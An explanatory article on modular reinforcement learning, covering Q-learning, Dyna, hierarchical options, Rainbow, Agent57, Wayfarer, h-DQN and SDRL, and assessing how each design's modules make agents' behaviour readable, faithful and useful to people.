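# Modularity in reinforcement learning: combining standard extensions, and what it does for transparency

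## Reinforcement learning, its common extensions, and what makes an agent transparent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, receives a numerical reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used the method to train agents for many tasks, including playing games and controlling robots.

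Basic reinforcement learning algorithms learn slowly on hard tasks, so researchers have developed standard extensions, such as subgoals, a learned model of the world, rewards for curiosity, and several value estimates kept in parallel. An agent with such extensions often has modules, meaning parts with their own job and a definable interface to the other parts. An undivided agent has no designed modules and uses a single network, trained end to end, to turn observations into actions. Dividing an agent into modules affects performance, because the modules can help or hinder one another, and it may also affect transparency. If one module picks a subgoal and another carries it out, a person may be able to learn what the agent is doing by looking at the subgoal. However, an agent can score well without being transparent in this way, and even clearly separated modules can reveal very little.

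### States, rewards and Q-values

In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Richard Sutton tested agents on a small maze that illustrates the basic concepts. The maze is a 6-by-9 grid in which some squares are walls and each open square is a state. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to move into a wall. It receives a reward of 1 for stepping into the goal square and 0 for every other step. It starts without knowing the layout.

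A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Here, it gives a direction, or a set of probabilities over directions, for every square. Comparing policies also requires a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the discounted future reward expected after taking that action and following the policy from then on. If γ is 0.9 and each trip ends at the goal, stepping into the goal from the square next to it has a Q-value of 1. The best move has a Q-value of 0.9 from one square further back and 0.81 from two. An agent with correct Q-values needs no map or plan, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each square.

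Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these numbers from experience. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it makes one change:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better informed one, based on the reward just received and the best Q-value at the next square. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference to close. If every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5, the first successful trip changes only the Q-value of the last step, which rises from 0 to 0.5. If the agent takes the same route again, the value of the step before it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and that of the last step to 0.75. Each repeat of the route spreads information about the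 goal one square further back.

A table of Q-values can work for a maze, but it is impractical for a video game, where the agent may never see exactly the same screen twice. The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a Q-value for every action, so what the agent learns on one screen carries over to similar ones. To stabilise training, the agent learns from random samples of its stored experience and computes its learning targets from an older copy of the network, which it refreshes periodically. In 2015 DQN learned 49 Atari games from the pixels and score alone, using the same architecture and settings for all of them, and performed at a level comparable to a professional human games tester.

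When an agent stores its Q-values in a table, anyone can look up a square and see why the agent turned left. DQN also produces a Q-value for each action, but its choices are harder to explain because the computation behind those values is spread across the network's weights. DQN is the standard example of an agent that isn't divided into modules.

### Subgoals, predictions and self-made rewards

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a higher level chooses subgoals or skills, and a lower level carries them out. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gives the usual formal definition of a skill, which it calls an option. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option, the policy π selects actions while the option runs, and the termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops in each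 state. In the paper's example of opening a door, I is the set of states with a door present, π covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and β ends the option once the door is open. The agent then picks another option. A single action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so the agent can learn Q-values for skills and single actions in the same way.

Earlier theory had treated such extended actions as indivisible units. Sutton and colleagues pointed out that options are themselves policies, which a designer can examine and change. Once an agent runs options, the state alone no longer determines what it will do. For example, a robot in a hallway may walk towards the door under one option and away from it under another. To predict the next step, a person has to know which option is running, and a hierarchical agent stores that information in one definite place.

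What the person finds there depends on the type of hierarchy. *Intelligent problem-solving as integrated hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Eppe, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes agents whose higher level selects from a stock of skills from agents whose higher level selects a subgoal, which is an intermediate state to reach. A skill specifies what to do but not where it will lead, whereas a subgoal leaves open how to reach the state. "Skill 7" therefore explains little until somebody has worked out what that skill does, while a target position can make sense straight away if the agent represents positions in a form that a person can interpret.

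The second extension, a world model, addresses the question "what would happen if?" It is a learned predictor of what follows from the agent's actions. An agent can consult it just before acting, by simulating several courses of action and taking the best, or it can use the model in the background, as a source of extra practice. Sutton's Dyna family does the latter. In its Q-learning form, Dyna-Q, the loop goes roughly like this:

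1. Take an action in the real maze and observe the reward and the next state.
2. Apply the Q-learning update.
3. Record in the model what the action led to.
4. Repeat k times: pick a state and an action, get the outcome from the model, and apply the same update as if the step had really happened.

Sutton ran the maze experiment with a related version, Dyna-AHC, which stores the policy and the value estimates separately. With no simulated steps (k = 0), the agent learned only by trial and error, and halfway through the second trip it had learned just the last step of the route. With 100 simulated steps for every real one, by the same point it had worked out good moves for a large part of the maze, and by the fourth trip it generally followed the shortest path.

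Neither agent learns anything until it first reaches the goal by chance, because every reward before then is 0. Intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself, is meant to help in this situation and, more generally, to guide the agent towards what is worth trying. In hierarchical agents, according to Eppe and colleagues, it most often rewards the lower level for reaching a subgoal. Outside hierarchies, a common form is curiosity, where the agent receives a reward proportional to its world model's prediction error. This drives the agent towards things it has not yet learned to predict, but also towards things that are impossible to predict. A television showing white noise produces prediction errors for ever, so a curious agent may keep watching it, which researchers call the noisy TV problem.

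### Three ways to combine extensions

The extensions depend on one another, since a reward for reaching subgoals requires a hierarchy and this kind of curiosity requires a predictor. There is more than one way to combine them in one agent, and the choice considerably affects what a person can later see of its workings.

The simplest way to combine extensions is to change one learning rule, as Sutton did in a variant called Dyna-Q+. For each square and action, the agent counts the time steps n since it last tried that action there in the real environment. The update adds a bonus ε√n to the reward r, where ε is a small constant, so actions become more attractive the longer they go untried. The agent may also simulate actions it has never tried, so planning with the model carries the bonus back to distant squares, which neither the model nor the bonus would do alone.

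Sutton then changed the maze partway through training. When a wall closed the short route and a longer one opened, Dyna-Q found the new route after about 800 steps with or without the bonus, while Dyna-AHC got stuck. When a shortcut opened and the old route stayed available, only the agent with the bonus found it. Before the shortcut appeared, that agent received slightly less reward than the others because it kept retrying actions it had good reason to avoid. In a maze that never changed, it would eventually fall behind permanently.

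The bonus also makes Q-values harder to interpret. A Q-value that would otherwise forecast only the reward from the goal now includes accumulated curiosity too, and the table doesn't separate the two. A high value for "left" could mean that the goal lies to the left, or only that the agent has not gone left lately. Rainbow, an Atari agent that merges several improvements into DQN, took this way of combining extensions much further.

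Alternatively, a designer adds networks and trains them together, for instance a higher-level network that sets subgoals and a lower-level one that pursues them. This can benefit both. Eppe and colleagues note that a curious higher level may act as a curriculum for the lower one by setting subgoals that are neither too easy nor too hard. But each network must keep adjusting as the other changes. As the lower level improves, subgoals it could not reach become easy, and the higher level's estimates go out of date. Joint training also favors whatever signal between the networks raises reward, and there is no particular reason to expect a person to understand that signal.

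The remaining way is to join components built or trained separately. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023), a survey of modular neural networks, counts reinforcement learning's options as modules and describes the same range of choices: training modules jointly with the rest of the network, adding them one after another as new tasks arrive, or attaching them afterwards to a network whose weights stay frozen. An example of joining separate components in reinforcement learning is a symbolic planner that chooses the high-level steps, placed on top of a learned motor controller. The designer has to decide what the signals between the parts mean before the parts can work together, which makes the system easier to understand. The designer can also replace one part without changing the others. However, the parts cannot adapt to one another's weaknesses. A planner that assumes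 the robot can grasp a cup will keep assuming so after repeated failures, unless someone has provided a way to report those failures to the planner.

Real agents mix these. Even in Dyna-Q+, the exploration bonus is part of the update rule, while the world model is a separate learner.

### The integration problem

Eppe and colleagues begin with a New Caledonian crow that uses a stick to pull a stone out of a tube, then uses the stone to release food. The crow had never seen this arrangement before, but solved it after a brief inspection, without trial and error. The researchers trace such problem-solving to intrinsic motivation, mental simulation, and abstraction of both actions and states, and compare these mechanisms with those used by hierarchical agents in the literature. They find that computer scientists had already implemented most of the mechanisms, but separately.

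Only 9 of the 50 papers they surveyed used curiosity or a reward for diverse skills, and only one method simulated the future on more than one level of the hierarchy. They knew of no agent that trained a whole hierarchy by background planning on several levels, which would be the hierarchical equivalent of Dyna.

They argue that nobody had combined these extensions partly because of timing. A high-level model predicts what happens when the lower level pursues a subgoal, so it has little stable data to learn from until the lower level has mostly finished learning. Curiosity makes this worse, because a high-level prediction can fail just because the lower-level skill is still unreliable, and a naive curiosity reward counts that failure as a discovery. They also object that most agents use the same description of the world at every level. Planning requires knowing that an object is graspable,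 but its exact shape matters only for controlling the hand. Reward is a weak signal for learning which details matter at each level.

One remedy they propose is to reinterpret failures. If the lower level was told to reach A and ended up at B, the agent can store the episode as a successful attempt at B. This gives the higher level usable data before the lower level performs well. Researchers had already trained policies this way, but extending the method to high-level world models was only a suggestion.

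The count is good evidence that few people had tried these combinations. It is weaker evidence that they would work well, because that claim rests on cognitive theories that Eppe and colleagues themselves call contentious. Researchers have since tried some of the combinations. Director, an agent from later in 2022, combined subgoals, a learned world model and an exploration reward. In 2023, Rietz and colleagues combined a hierarchy with reward decomposition, in which the agent keeps separate value estimates for separate kinds of reward. They did this to make the agent explainable, using the hierarchy to explain the policy as a whole and the separate values to explain single actions.

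*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, notes that researchers first developed hierarchical agents to improve performance and generalisation, not explainability. Of the 20 works on hierarchical policies in the review, 12 focus on interpretability.

### Readable, faithful, useful

A claim that an agent is transparent is hard to assess without knowing which of several meanings of "transparent" is intended. Three tests are worth distinguishing.

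A module is readable if a person can interpret its signals. For example, a person can interpret a subgoal labelled "fetch the key", but not a list of 512 unlabelled numbers. Drawing an agent as boxes and arrows does not show that its modules are readable. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) defines an architecture as fixing which modules exist, how they connect and what passes in and out, but not how they work inside. Two agents with the same diagram can therefore work in radically different ways.

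An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually causes the behaviour. A readable signal can easily be unfaithful. For example, a higher level may output the subgoal "fetch the key" when the lower level has learned to ignore subgoals and go to the nearest object. The label is clear, and it even looks correct when the key happens to be nearest. To test it, an experimenter has to intervene by changing the subgoal to "open the door" while holding everything else fixed, and see whether the agent changes course. Ablation, which means removing a component and measuring the drop in performance, is a weaker check because it can show that the component matters without showing that its label is correct.

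The same concern applies to a whole family of explanation methods. Saulières distinguishes policies that are interpretable by their form, such as a set of rules or a decision tree that itself chooses the actions, from surrogates, which are readable models trained afterwards to imitate an opaque agent. The review lists 54 works on interpretable policies and 34 on surrogates. A surrogate may match the agent on nearly every action in testing but compute those actions differently, so the two can diverge in situations the tests did not cover.

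Finally, an explanation is useful to people if it measurably improves what they can predict, judge or repair. Faithfulness does not guarantee this. For example, after the shortcut has opened, the Q-values of the Dyna-Q agent without the exploration bonus are readable and are exactly what drives its choices. But someone who studied the table would see a sound route to the goal and no sign that the agent would miss a better one indefinitely, because the table does not show how the agent explores.

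An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. A rough account that is right about ordinary cases will improve people's predictions of those cases, but it may mislead them badly in the rare cases where they most need an explanation. The last test therefore needs human participants and a specific task, and the choice of task matters. Knowing the current subgoal should help someone predict an agent's next few moves, but it will help an engineer much less in working out why training produced that subgoal.

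## Rainbow and Agent57: many extensions on one Atari learner

Dyna-Q+ combined curiosity with planning by adding one term to the Q-learning update. Rainbow, an Atari agent from DeepMind, changes the update in several places at once. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) added six published extensions to DQN, each of which had improved it by itself, to find out which of the improvements add up when combined. Agent57 (2020) kept some of the same components and added curiosity, along with a controller that sets how curious the agent is.

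Later agents score higher or learn far faster than Rainbow and Agent57. These two are still worth studying because researchers removed their parts one at a time and published the results.

### Six changes to one update

DQN applies the Q-learning update to stored steps and takes the maximum Q-value at the next state from an older copy of its network, called the target network. Rainbow's extensions change different parts of this procedure.

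Double Q-learning changes how the agent computes the target. Every value estimate contains some error, and taking the maximum favours actions whose values are overestimated. If two actions are each worth 4 and the network estimates them at 4.5 and 3, the maximum is 4.5, and the update spreads the overestimate to earlier states. Rainbow instead uses the current network, called the online network, to choose the action, and takes that action's value from the target network. An overestimate in one network then inflates the target less, unless the other network shares the error.

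Multi-step learning changes the target too. DQN's target combines one real reward with an estimate of later rewards, while Rainbow's uses three real rewards before the estimate. In the maze, information about the goal would spread back three squares per update instead of one.

With distributional learning, the network predicts a distribution of returns for each action instead of only their average, the Q-value. A return is the discounted sum of future rewards. Rainbow assigns probabilities to 51 possible returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. A guaranteed return of 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10 have the same Q-value but different distributions. The agent still picks the action with the highest average return.

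Dueling networks split the last layers of the network into two branches. One estimates how good the state is, and the other estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better or worse it is than the average action. For example, Q-values of 4.5 and 3 become a state value of 3.75 with advantages of 0.75 and −0.75. This helps in states where the choice of action hardly matters, because the agent can learn the state's value from whichever action it took.

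Prioritised replay changes which stored steps the agent learns from. It favours those where its last prediction was furthest off.

Finally, noisy networks change how the agent explores. DQN occasionally takes a random action. Rainbow instead adds random noise inside the network and learns how strong the noise should be, so it can explore less in familiar situations.

### Making the parts fit together

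Suppose the agent replays three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 1, the discount is 0.99, and the steps end in a state with two actions. The online network values these actions at 4 and 5, and the target network values them at 4.5 and 3. The agent computes its target as follows:

1. The discounted rewards come to 0 + 0 + 0.99² × 1 = 0.98.
2. The online network prefers the second action, because 5 is more than 4.
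3. The target network values that action at 3. Discounted over three steps, this is 0.99³ × 3 = 2.91.
4. The target is 0.98 + 2.91 = 3.89.

Without double Q-learning, the agent would take the target network's own maximum, 4.5, and the target would be 0.98 + 4.37 = 5.35.

In Rainbow, these values are averages of distributions, so the agent shifts a whole distribution. It multiplies each of the 51 possible returns by 0.97 and adds 0.98. A return of 4 becomes 4.86, which lies between the permitted returns 4.8 and 5.2, so the agent divides its probability between them. A return of 10 becomes 10.68, which is above the maximum, so the agent counts it as 10. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the predicted distribution is from this target.

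Prioritised replay changed as a result. The standard version ranks steps by the error in the Q-value. Hessel and colleagues could have kept it by using the average of each predicted distribution, but they ranked steps by the KL loss because that is what the agent is trained to reduce. They suggest that this may also work better when outcomes are random. If a reward depends on a coin flip, the average never matches the actual reward, so the standard version keeps replaying the step even after the agent has learned all it can from it. The KL loss can keep falling as the agent learns the odds.

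The dueling branches also needed adapting. The state branch outputs 51 numbers, one for each possible return, and the action branch outputs 51 for each action. For each action and possible return, the agent adds the two branches' outputs, then converts the sums into probabilities. This makes the branches harder to interpret, because the state branch outputs 51 intermediate values instead of the single number for how good the state is that it gives in an ordinary dueling network.

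### What each extension contributed

Hessel and colleagues tested Rainbow on 57 Atari games, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0% and a human expert's average gets 100%. Rainbow's median score was 223%, against 79% for DQN. It matched DQN's final performance after 7 million frames of a 200-million-frame run. When play began from positions in human games, which the agent had not reached by itself, Rainbow's median was 153% and DQN's was 68%. Some of Rainbow's skill therefore depended on familiar openings, but it still outscored DQN without them.

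The Rainbow paper then removed one extension at a time. The table compares the results with the scores of simpler agents that had only one or two of the extensions.

| Extension | Median score in a simpler agent (DQN: 79%) | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised replay | 140%, with double Q-learning | Large drop |
| Multi-step learning | No comparable figure | Large drop |
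| Distributional learning | 164% | Falls behind after about 40 million frames |
| Noisy networks | 118% | Lower median, but some games improve |
| Dueling networks | 151%, with double Q-learning | No significant change in the median |
| Double Q-learning | 117% | Little change in the median |

The full agent beat the versions without prioritised replay or multi-step learning in 53 of the 57 games. The last two rows are more puzzling. Removing double Q-learning or dueling networks seemed to make little difference to Rainbow, although adding double Q-learning to DQN had raised its score from 79% to 117%, and adding dueling networks as well had raised it to 151%.

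Hessel and colleagues offer an explanation for why double Q-learning made little difference in Rainbow. Rainbow clips each reward to between −1 and 1, but rewards accumulate, and the actual returns were often above 10. The agent cannot represent returns that high, so it underestimates them. Double Q-learning corrects overestimation, which this limit may already have been reducing. They note that double Q-learning might matter more with a wider range. The hypothesis is plausible, but they did not report a run with a wider range to test it.

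An ablation measures what a part adds when all the other parts are present. If two parts do the same job, removing either one has little effect, but removing both could still hurt the agent. Rainbow's six extensions can be switched on and off in 64 combinations, and the ablations test only the full agent and the six versions with one extension removed. Testing all 64 was unrealistic. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) estimates that evaluating Rainbow with five runs per game takes 34,200 GPU hours, so all 64 combinations would take about 2.2 million.

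### Later checks on the same parts

Obando-Ceron and Castro repeated the additions and removals on four classic control tasks and five miniature Atari games, where training takes less compute. The full combination was still the best choice overall, but the contributions of individual parts changed. Distributional learning had looked valuable on Atari, but here adding it to DQN alone sometimes hurt performance, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes helped.

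Obando-Ceron and Castro also found that the choice of loss function, which had not been counted as an extension, could matter as much as the extensions. DQN agents usually train with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors. When trained with the ordinary squared error instead, and a newer optimiser than the original DQN had, plain DQN did much better on all of these tasks and sometimes beat the full Rainbow. Some of an extension's apparent benefit may therefore depend on comparing it with a weak baseline.

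Rainbow implements only half of Double Q-learning. The original method trains two Q-functions, but Rainbow's second Q-function is the target network, which is an older copy of the first. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that an agent using this version still overestimated action values in all 57 games except Montezuma's Revenge. When they trained two Q-functions that share most of one network, the agent outperformed the older version on 47 of the 57 games.

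However, less overestimation did not reliably mean better play. Fully separate networks reduced overestimation further, often into underestimation, but scored lower than networks with shared layers. Giving each separate network its own stored experience as well reduced overestimation again but made performance much worse. With more separation, each Q-function learns from less. Nagarajan and colleagues say it is not yet clear how their method combines with the rest of Rainbow, so the question about the limited scale is still open.

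The most direct successor to Rainbow is *Beyond The Rainbow*, or BTR (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024). It added six newer components and raised the interquartile mean, the average after dropping the top and bottom quarters of results, from 1.9 times the human score to 7.4. Training took under 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC. The best agents reach 9.6 by the same measure but need far more computation.

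BTR removed double Q-learning. It uses Munchausen reinforcement learning, which averages over the next actions instead of taking the maximum, so there is no maximum left to correct. BTR also replaced the 51 fixed returns with implicit quantile networks (IQN), which have no upper or lower limit. If Hessel and colleagues are right about clipping, removing those limits should have made double Q-learning more valuable, but Munchausen reinforcement learning made it unnecessary.

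The largest single contribution to BTR came from a bigger image-processing network, which doesn't change the learning rule. Dueling networks made no clear difference in a test on one game, and Clark and colleagues kept them partly for continuity with Rainbow. BTR also scores 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must complete a long sequence of actions before it gets any reward, and better updates do little if it never reaches one. Rainbow scored 500 there, and a human gets about 4,750.

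### Never Give Up and Agent57

DeepMind designed Never Give Up for such games, with a curiosity reward meant to last. Simpler novelty rewards shrink each time the agent returns to a place, until it has no reason to explore. The survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this problem vanishing intrinsic rewards.

The agent in *Never Give Up* (2020) starts every episode with an empty memory. At each step it compares the current observation with those in memory, using a learned representation of what the agent can control. It receives more reward the more they differ, and then stores the observation. A second measure, of novelty over the whole of training, multiplies this reward by a factor between 1 and 5. Since the factor never falls below 1, the agent still earns some reward the first time it enters a room in an episode, even if it has seen that room in many earlier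 episodes.

The agent learns 32 policies together, each with its own curiosity weight β and discount factor. A policy's total reward is the game reward plus β times the intrinsic reward. Policies with a high β explore, and those with a β near 0 try to maximize the game score.

One network had to learn the values for all 32 policies, and it could fail badly. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) shows the problem in a 15-by-15 room containing one coin. Taking the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A policy that plays for score should go straight to the coin, while one driven by curiosity should avoid it and visit everything else. As the designers put more weight on curiosity, the network's score-seeking policy failed to get the coin more often.

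Agent57 uses two networks, one for each kind of reward, and adds their outputs:

Q = Q_extrinsic + β × Q_intrinsic

Suppose going left has an extrinsic value of 2 and an intrinsic value of 1, while going right has values of 1.5 and 4. With β at 0.1, the totals are 2.1 and 1.9, so the agent goes left. With β at 0.3, they are 2.3 and 2.7, so it goes right. A single network trained on the combined reward would in principle learn the same totals, but separate networks can each adapt to the size and noisiness of their own reward. In the coin room, using separate networks made the agent far less sensitive to the curiosity weight.

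Agent57 also uses a bandit algorithm to choose among the 32 policies, whereas Never Give Up gave them all equal time. The algorithm tracks how well each choice has performed recently and favours the best while still trying the others. At the start of each episode, it selects a pair of β and discount, and its reward is the game score at the end. With a discount of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth practically nothing, while at 0.9999 it keeps 90% of its value. In Skiing, the agent receives its reward only at the end of the run, so it needs the higher discount, but fixing the discount that high made training very unstable across the full set of games.

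Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. MuZero, which plans with a learned model, had a higher median score but beat the benchmark on only 51 games and learned almost nothing on some of the other six. Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for the last one, Skiing. At Atari's 60 frames a second, 78 billion frames is about 41 years of continuous play.

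Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues ran their ablations on ten especially hard games, with each score capped at the human level. Removing the separate networks reduced Agent57's performance by more than 20%. Adding the bandit to R2D2, the agent on which Never Give Up was built, improved the average score by close to 20 percentage points. The bandit helped less when the agent already had separate networks, which the researchers attribute to overlap. Both can help when curiosity could outweigh the game score, because separate networks make the agent more robust and the bandit can choose a lower β.

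### Faster successors

In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) rebuilt Agent57 as MEME, an agent that beat the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames. The most important change was to compute targets from the online network, which spreads new information faster, while ignoring updates that would move the values too far from those of an older copy of the network. Normalising the errors helped less, and the researchers suspect that its effect overlaps with that of ignoring these updates.

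MEME also partly undid Agent57's split between extrinsic and intrinsic values. The two now share most of a network, and training compares only their total with the observed return. Suppose the correct values are 5 for the game score and 2 for weighted curiosity. Agent57 trains each value towards its own target, but MEME could output 3 and 4 with no error, because the total is still 7. When β is 0 the curiosity term disappears, so for that policy the extrinsic value still has to be right. Kapturowski and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition "no longer carries a strict semantic meaning". The combined loss made learning more efficient in most of the games they used for ablations.

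*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) introduces Wayfarer, an agent that adds options, which both Rainbow and Agent57 lack. Wayfarer uses Rainbow's components with IQN and discovers its own options. One network learns features of the screen that change slowly as the agent plays, such as which region of the game it is in. For each feature, the agent trains one option to increase it and another to decrease it, using the change in the feature as the intrinsic reward. The main network chooses among these options and the ordinary joystick actions.

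On the ten hard games, Wayfarer outperformed Rainbow and IQN and matched DreamerV3, an agent that learns from imagined experience. Options accounted for much of this performance, since the median at 100 million frames was 2.51 times as high with them as without. But Wayfarer never scored above zero in Pitfall!, and humans did at least as well as it on five of the ten games. After the same 200 million frames, MEME beat the human benchmark on 54 of the 57 Atari games, and so on at least seven of these ten. The comparison is not quite fair, because MEME collects experience from many copies of the game at once, while Wayfarer plays only one.

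### What a person can see

Ablations show that Rainbow learns worse without prioritised replay, on average, over many games and millions of frames. This helps explain the algorithm, but it doesn't explain why Rainbow jumped at a particular moment. Prioritised replay affects which memories the agent trains on. Like double Q-learning and multi-step learning, it plays no part in choosing actions once training is over. When Rainbow plays, it uses a single network to turn pixels into numbers, as DQN did.

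These numbers are somewhat more informative than DQN's, because a person could see from them whether the agent expects a safe return or a gamble. But they are predictions of clipped rewards, so a 10-point prize and a 1,000-point prize count the same, and a prediction of 10 may mean 10 points or any higher number. BTR's values are harder to interpret, since the Munchausen method adds a term to the reward that depends on how likely the agent was to take the action. The reasons for an action may also change quickly during training. Clark and colleagues found that a single update changed BTR's preferred action in 3.8% of states on the game Phoenix.

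Agent57 provides more to inspect. Someone could log the extrinsic and intrinsic values for every action and check whether the agent would have chosen the same action with β at 0. If not, the intrinsic value changed the choice. The agent's design nearly guarantees that this part of the explanation would be faithful, because the agent adds the two values and generally takes the action with the highest total. The explanation would also be quite limited, since a high intrinsic value indicates that the agent predicts novelty, but not what the novelty is. The extrinsic value is easy to misread, too. It forecasts the game score assuming the agent continues to follow its partly exploratory policy, so a low value may only mean that the agent is about to explore.

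The bandit's choices are easier to interpret, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues plotted them. In Skiing, the bandit settled on a high discount factor soon after the agent began to learn. In Gravitar and several other games, it started with exploratory, short-horizon policies and moved towards long-horizon policies aimed at increasing the score. The plots are helpful for understanding how training went, but readers can learn very little from them about single moves, because the bandit chooses only once per episode.

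They used the plot to argue that the settings should vary between games and over time, but did not test whether the plot or the split values work as explanations. A simple test would be to show people the two values, ask them to predict whether the agent will take a detour, and compare their accuracy with that of people who saw only the screen. Kapturowski and colleagues did not run such a test either, and it would make less sense for MEME, because the two values can trade off against each other.

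People can watch what Wayfarer's options do. Lintunen and Machado let single options run without stopping and found one in Montezuma's Revenge that moves right and climbs down ladders, and another that moves left by way of ropes. Both behaved the same way in rooms the agent had never visited. This is good evidence that the options are coherent skills, although the researchers selected the examples and call this part of their evidence anecdotal. But the options are only numbered, so a person has to watch each one to learn what it does. The options also keep changing as the features behind them change, so a description that fits an option early in training may be wrong later.

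## h-DQN, SDRL and CURIOUS: agents that pursue named subgoals

Designers gave h-DQN, SDRL and CURIOUS a list of named subgoals, such as "key" or "right door", whereas Wayfarer's options are numbered. The agents had to learn which subgoal to pursue and how to reach it. Anyone can read the name of the subgoal an agent is currently pursuing.

The first room of Montezuma's Revenge shows why subgoals help. The player has to climb down ladders, cross the floor past a skull that kills on contact, and pick up a key, which earns 100 points. Going back up and opening a door with the key earns another 300. The whole route takes more than 200 joystick actions, and nothing before the key earns any points. DQN typically scores 0 because its random exploration almost never reaches the key.

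### h-DQN: picking an object to reach

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent from two deep Q-networks. One, the meta-controller, chooses goals, and the other, the controller, chooses joystick actions. The agent, called h-DQN, plays as follows:

1. An object detector, which the researchers built for this game, finds candidate goals on the screen, such as ladders, doors and the key.
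2. The meta-controller looks at the last four frames and picks one of these objects.
3. The controller receives the same frames plus a mask, an extra image that marks where the chosen object is. It picks actions one at a time.
4. A component called the internal critic checks whether the player has reached the object. If so, it gives the controller an intrinsic reward.
5. When the player reaches the object, the meta-controller picks another. If the player dies first, the episode ends.

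Each network learns its own Q-values:

Q₁(s, a; g) = E[ r + γ max Q₁(s′, a′; g) ]

Q₂(s, g) = E[ F + γ max Q₂(s″, g′) ]

The controller's Q₁ is the value of action a when the goal is g, and r is the intrinsic reward for that step. The meta-controller's Q₂ is the value of choosing goal g. F is the total game score collected while the controller pursued g, and s″ is the state where it stopped. E denotes expected value.

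The second formula applies the discount once per goal instead of once per step, which makes distant rewards much easier to learn about. Suppose the door is 200 steps away and γ is 0.99. DQN discounts the 300 points for opening it to 300 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 40. If the route consists of three goals (a lower ladder, the key, the door), the meta-controller discounts the same points only to 300 × 0.99², or about 294.

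Kulkarni and colleagues trained the agent in two phases. For about 2.3 million steps, the meta-controller picked goals at random while the controller learned to reach them. The two networks then trained together for another 2 million steps. The agent first mastered easy goals, such as the middle ladder, and later the key and the bottom ladders. By the end it scored around 400 per episode, the maximum available in the first room. The best earlier deep reinforcement-learning system the researchers cite averaged 4.16.

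Much of this success may be due to the object detector, because a list of about six objects, most of them on the route to the reward, gives the agent a lot of information about the room. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) points out that h-DQN relied on goal pixels supplied by experts, whereas later methods look for subgoals in the agent's own experience.

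A smaller experiment gave the agent less help by making every state a possible goal, rather than only states picked as useful. The agent started in the second of six states in a row, and moving right worked only half the time. It received a reward of 1 for visiting the far right end before finishing at the far left, and 0.01 for going straight to the left. Ordinary Q-learning ended up with 0.01, while the hierarchical version, without neural networks, averaged about 0.13. Practising goals for their own sake therefore helped even when the goals weren't hand-picked, although only in a tiny problem.

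### SDRL: planning with symbols

h-DQN's meta-controller learns the order of goals by trial and error. In *SDRL*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2019) gave part of that job to a symbolic planner, a program that searches for a sequence of steps using facts and rules written in a formal language. For the first room they defined six locations: the middle platform, the right door, the key, the two lower ladders and a spot to the left of the skull. A few rules state what moving between locations changes. From these the agent gets 13 subtasks, such as "lower left ladder to key, without the key".

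The planner, a controller and a meta-controller then work in a loop:

1. The planner proposes a sequence of subtasks whose estimated total value is higher than that of the last plan.
2. The agent turns each subtask into an option. A hand-written vision program checks which facts are true of the current screen. The option can start on any screen that matches the subtask's first set of facts, and it stops on any screen that matches the second.
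3. The controller trains a policy for the option by deep Q-learning. It receives an intrinsic reward of 1 for completing the subtask and −1 for losing a life.
4. The meta-controller, which here evaluates subtasks instead of choosing them, checks how often the controller succeeded in the last 100 attempts. If the rate is below 90%, it gives the subtask a reward of −100. Otherwise the reward depends on what the subtask earns in the game. The meta-controller uses these rewards to estimate the subtask's long-run value.
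5. The planner receives the new values and looks for a better plan. The loop ends when there is none.

Untried subtasks start with optimistic values, so the planner is more likely to include them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a higher level may keep setting subgoals that the lower level cannot achieve, which is a common weakness of hierarchies. In SDRL, the penalty lowers the value of such subtasks until the planner stops using them.

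In the experiments, the controller never learned to go straight from the lower right ladder to the key, so the planner routed the agent through the lower left ladder instead. The controller learned ten of the 13 subtasks, at least for a time, and the final plan used seven. SDRL found a plan that collected the key after about 500,000 samples and converged on the full 400 points at around 1.5 million. In the same tests, h-DQN could not reliably score 400 even at 2.5 million.

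Planning may not be the only reason for the difference. Each SDRL subtask has a specified starting point as well as a destination, which Lyu and colleagues say made it easier to learn than an h-DQN goal. They also added double Q-learning and prioritised replay to the controller. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

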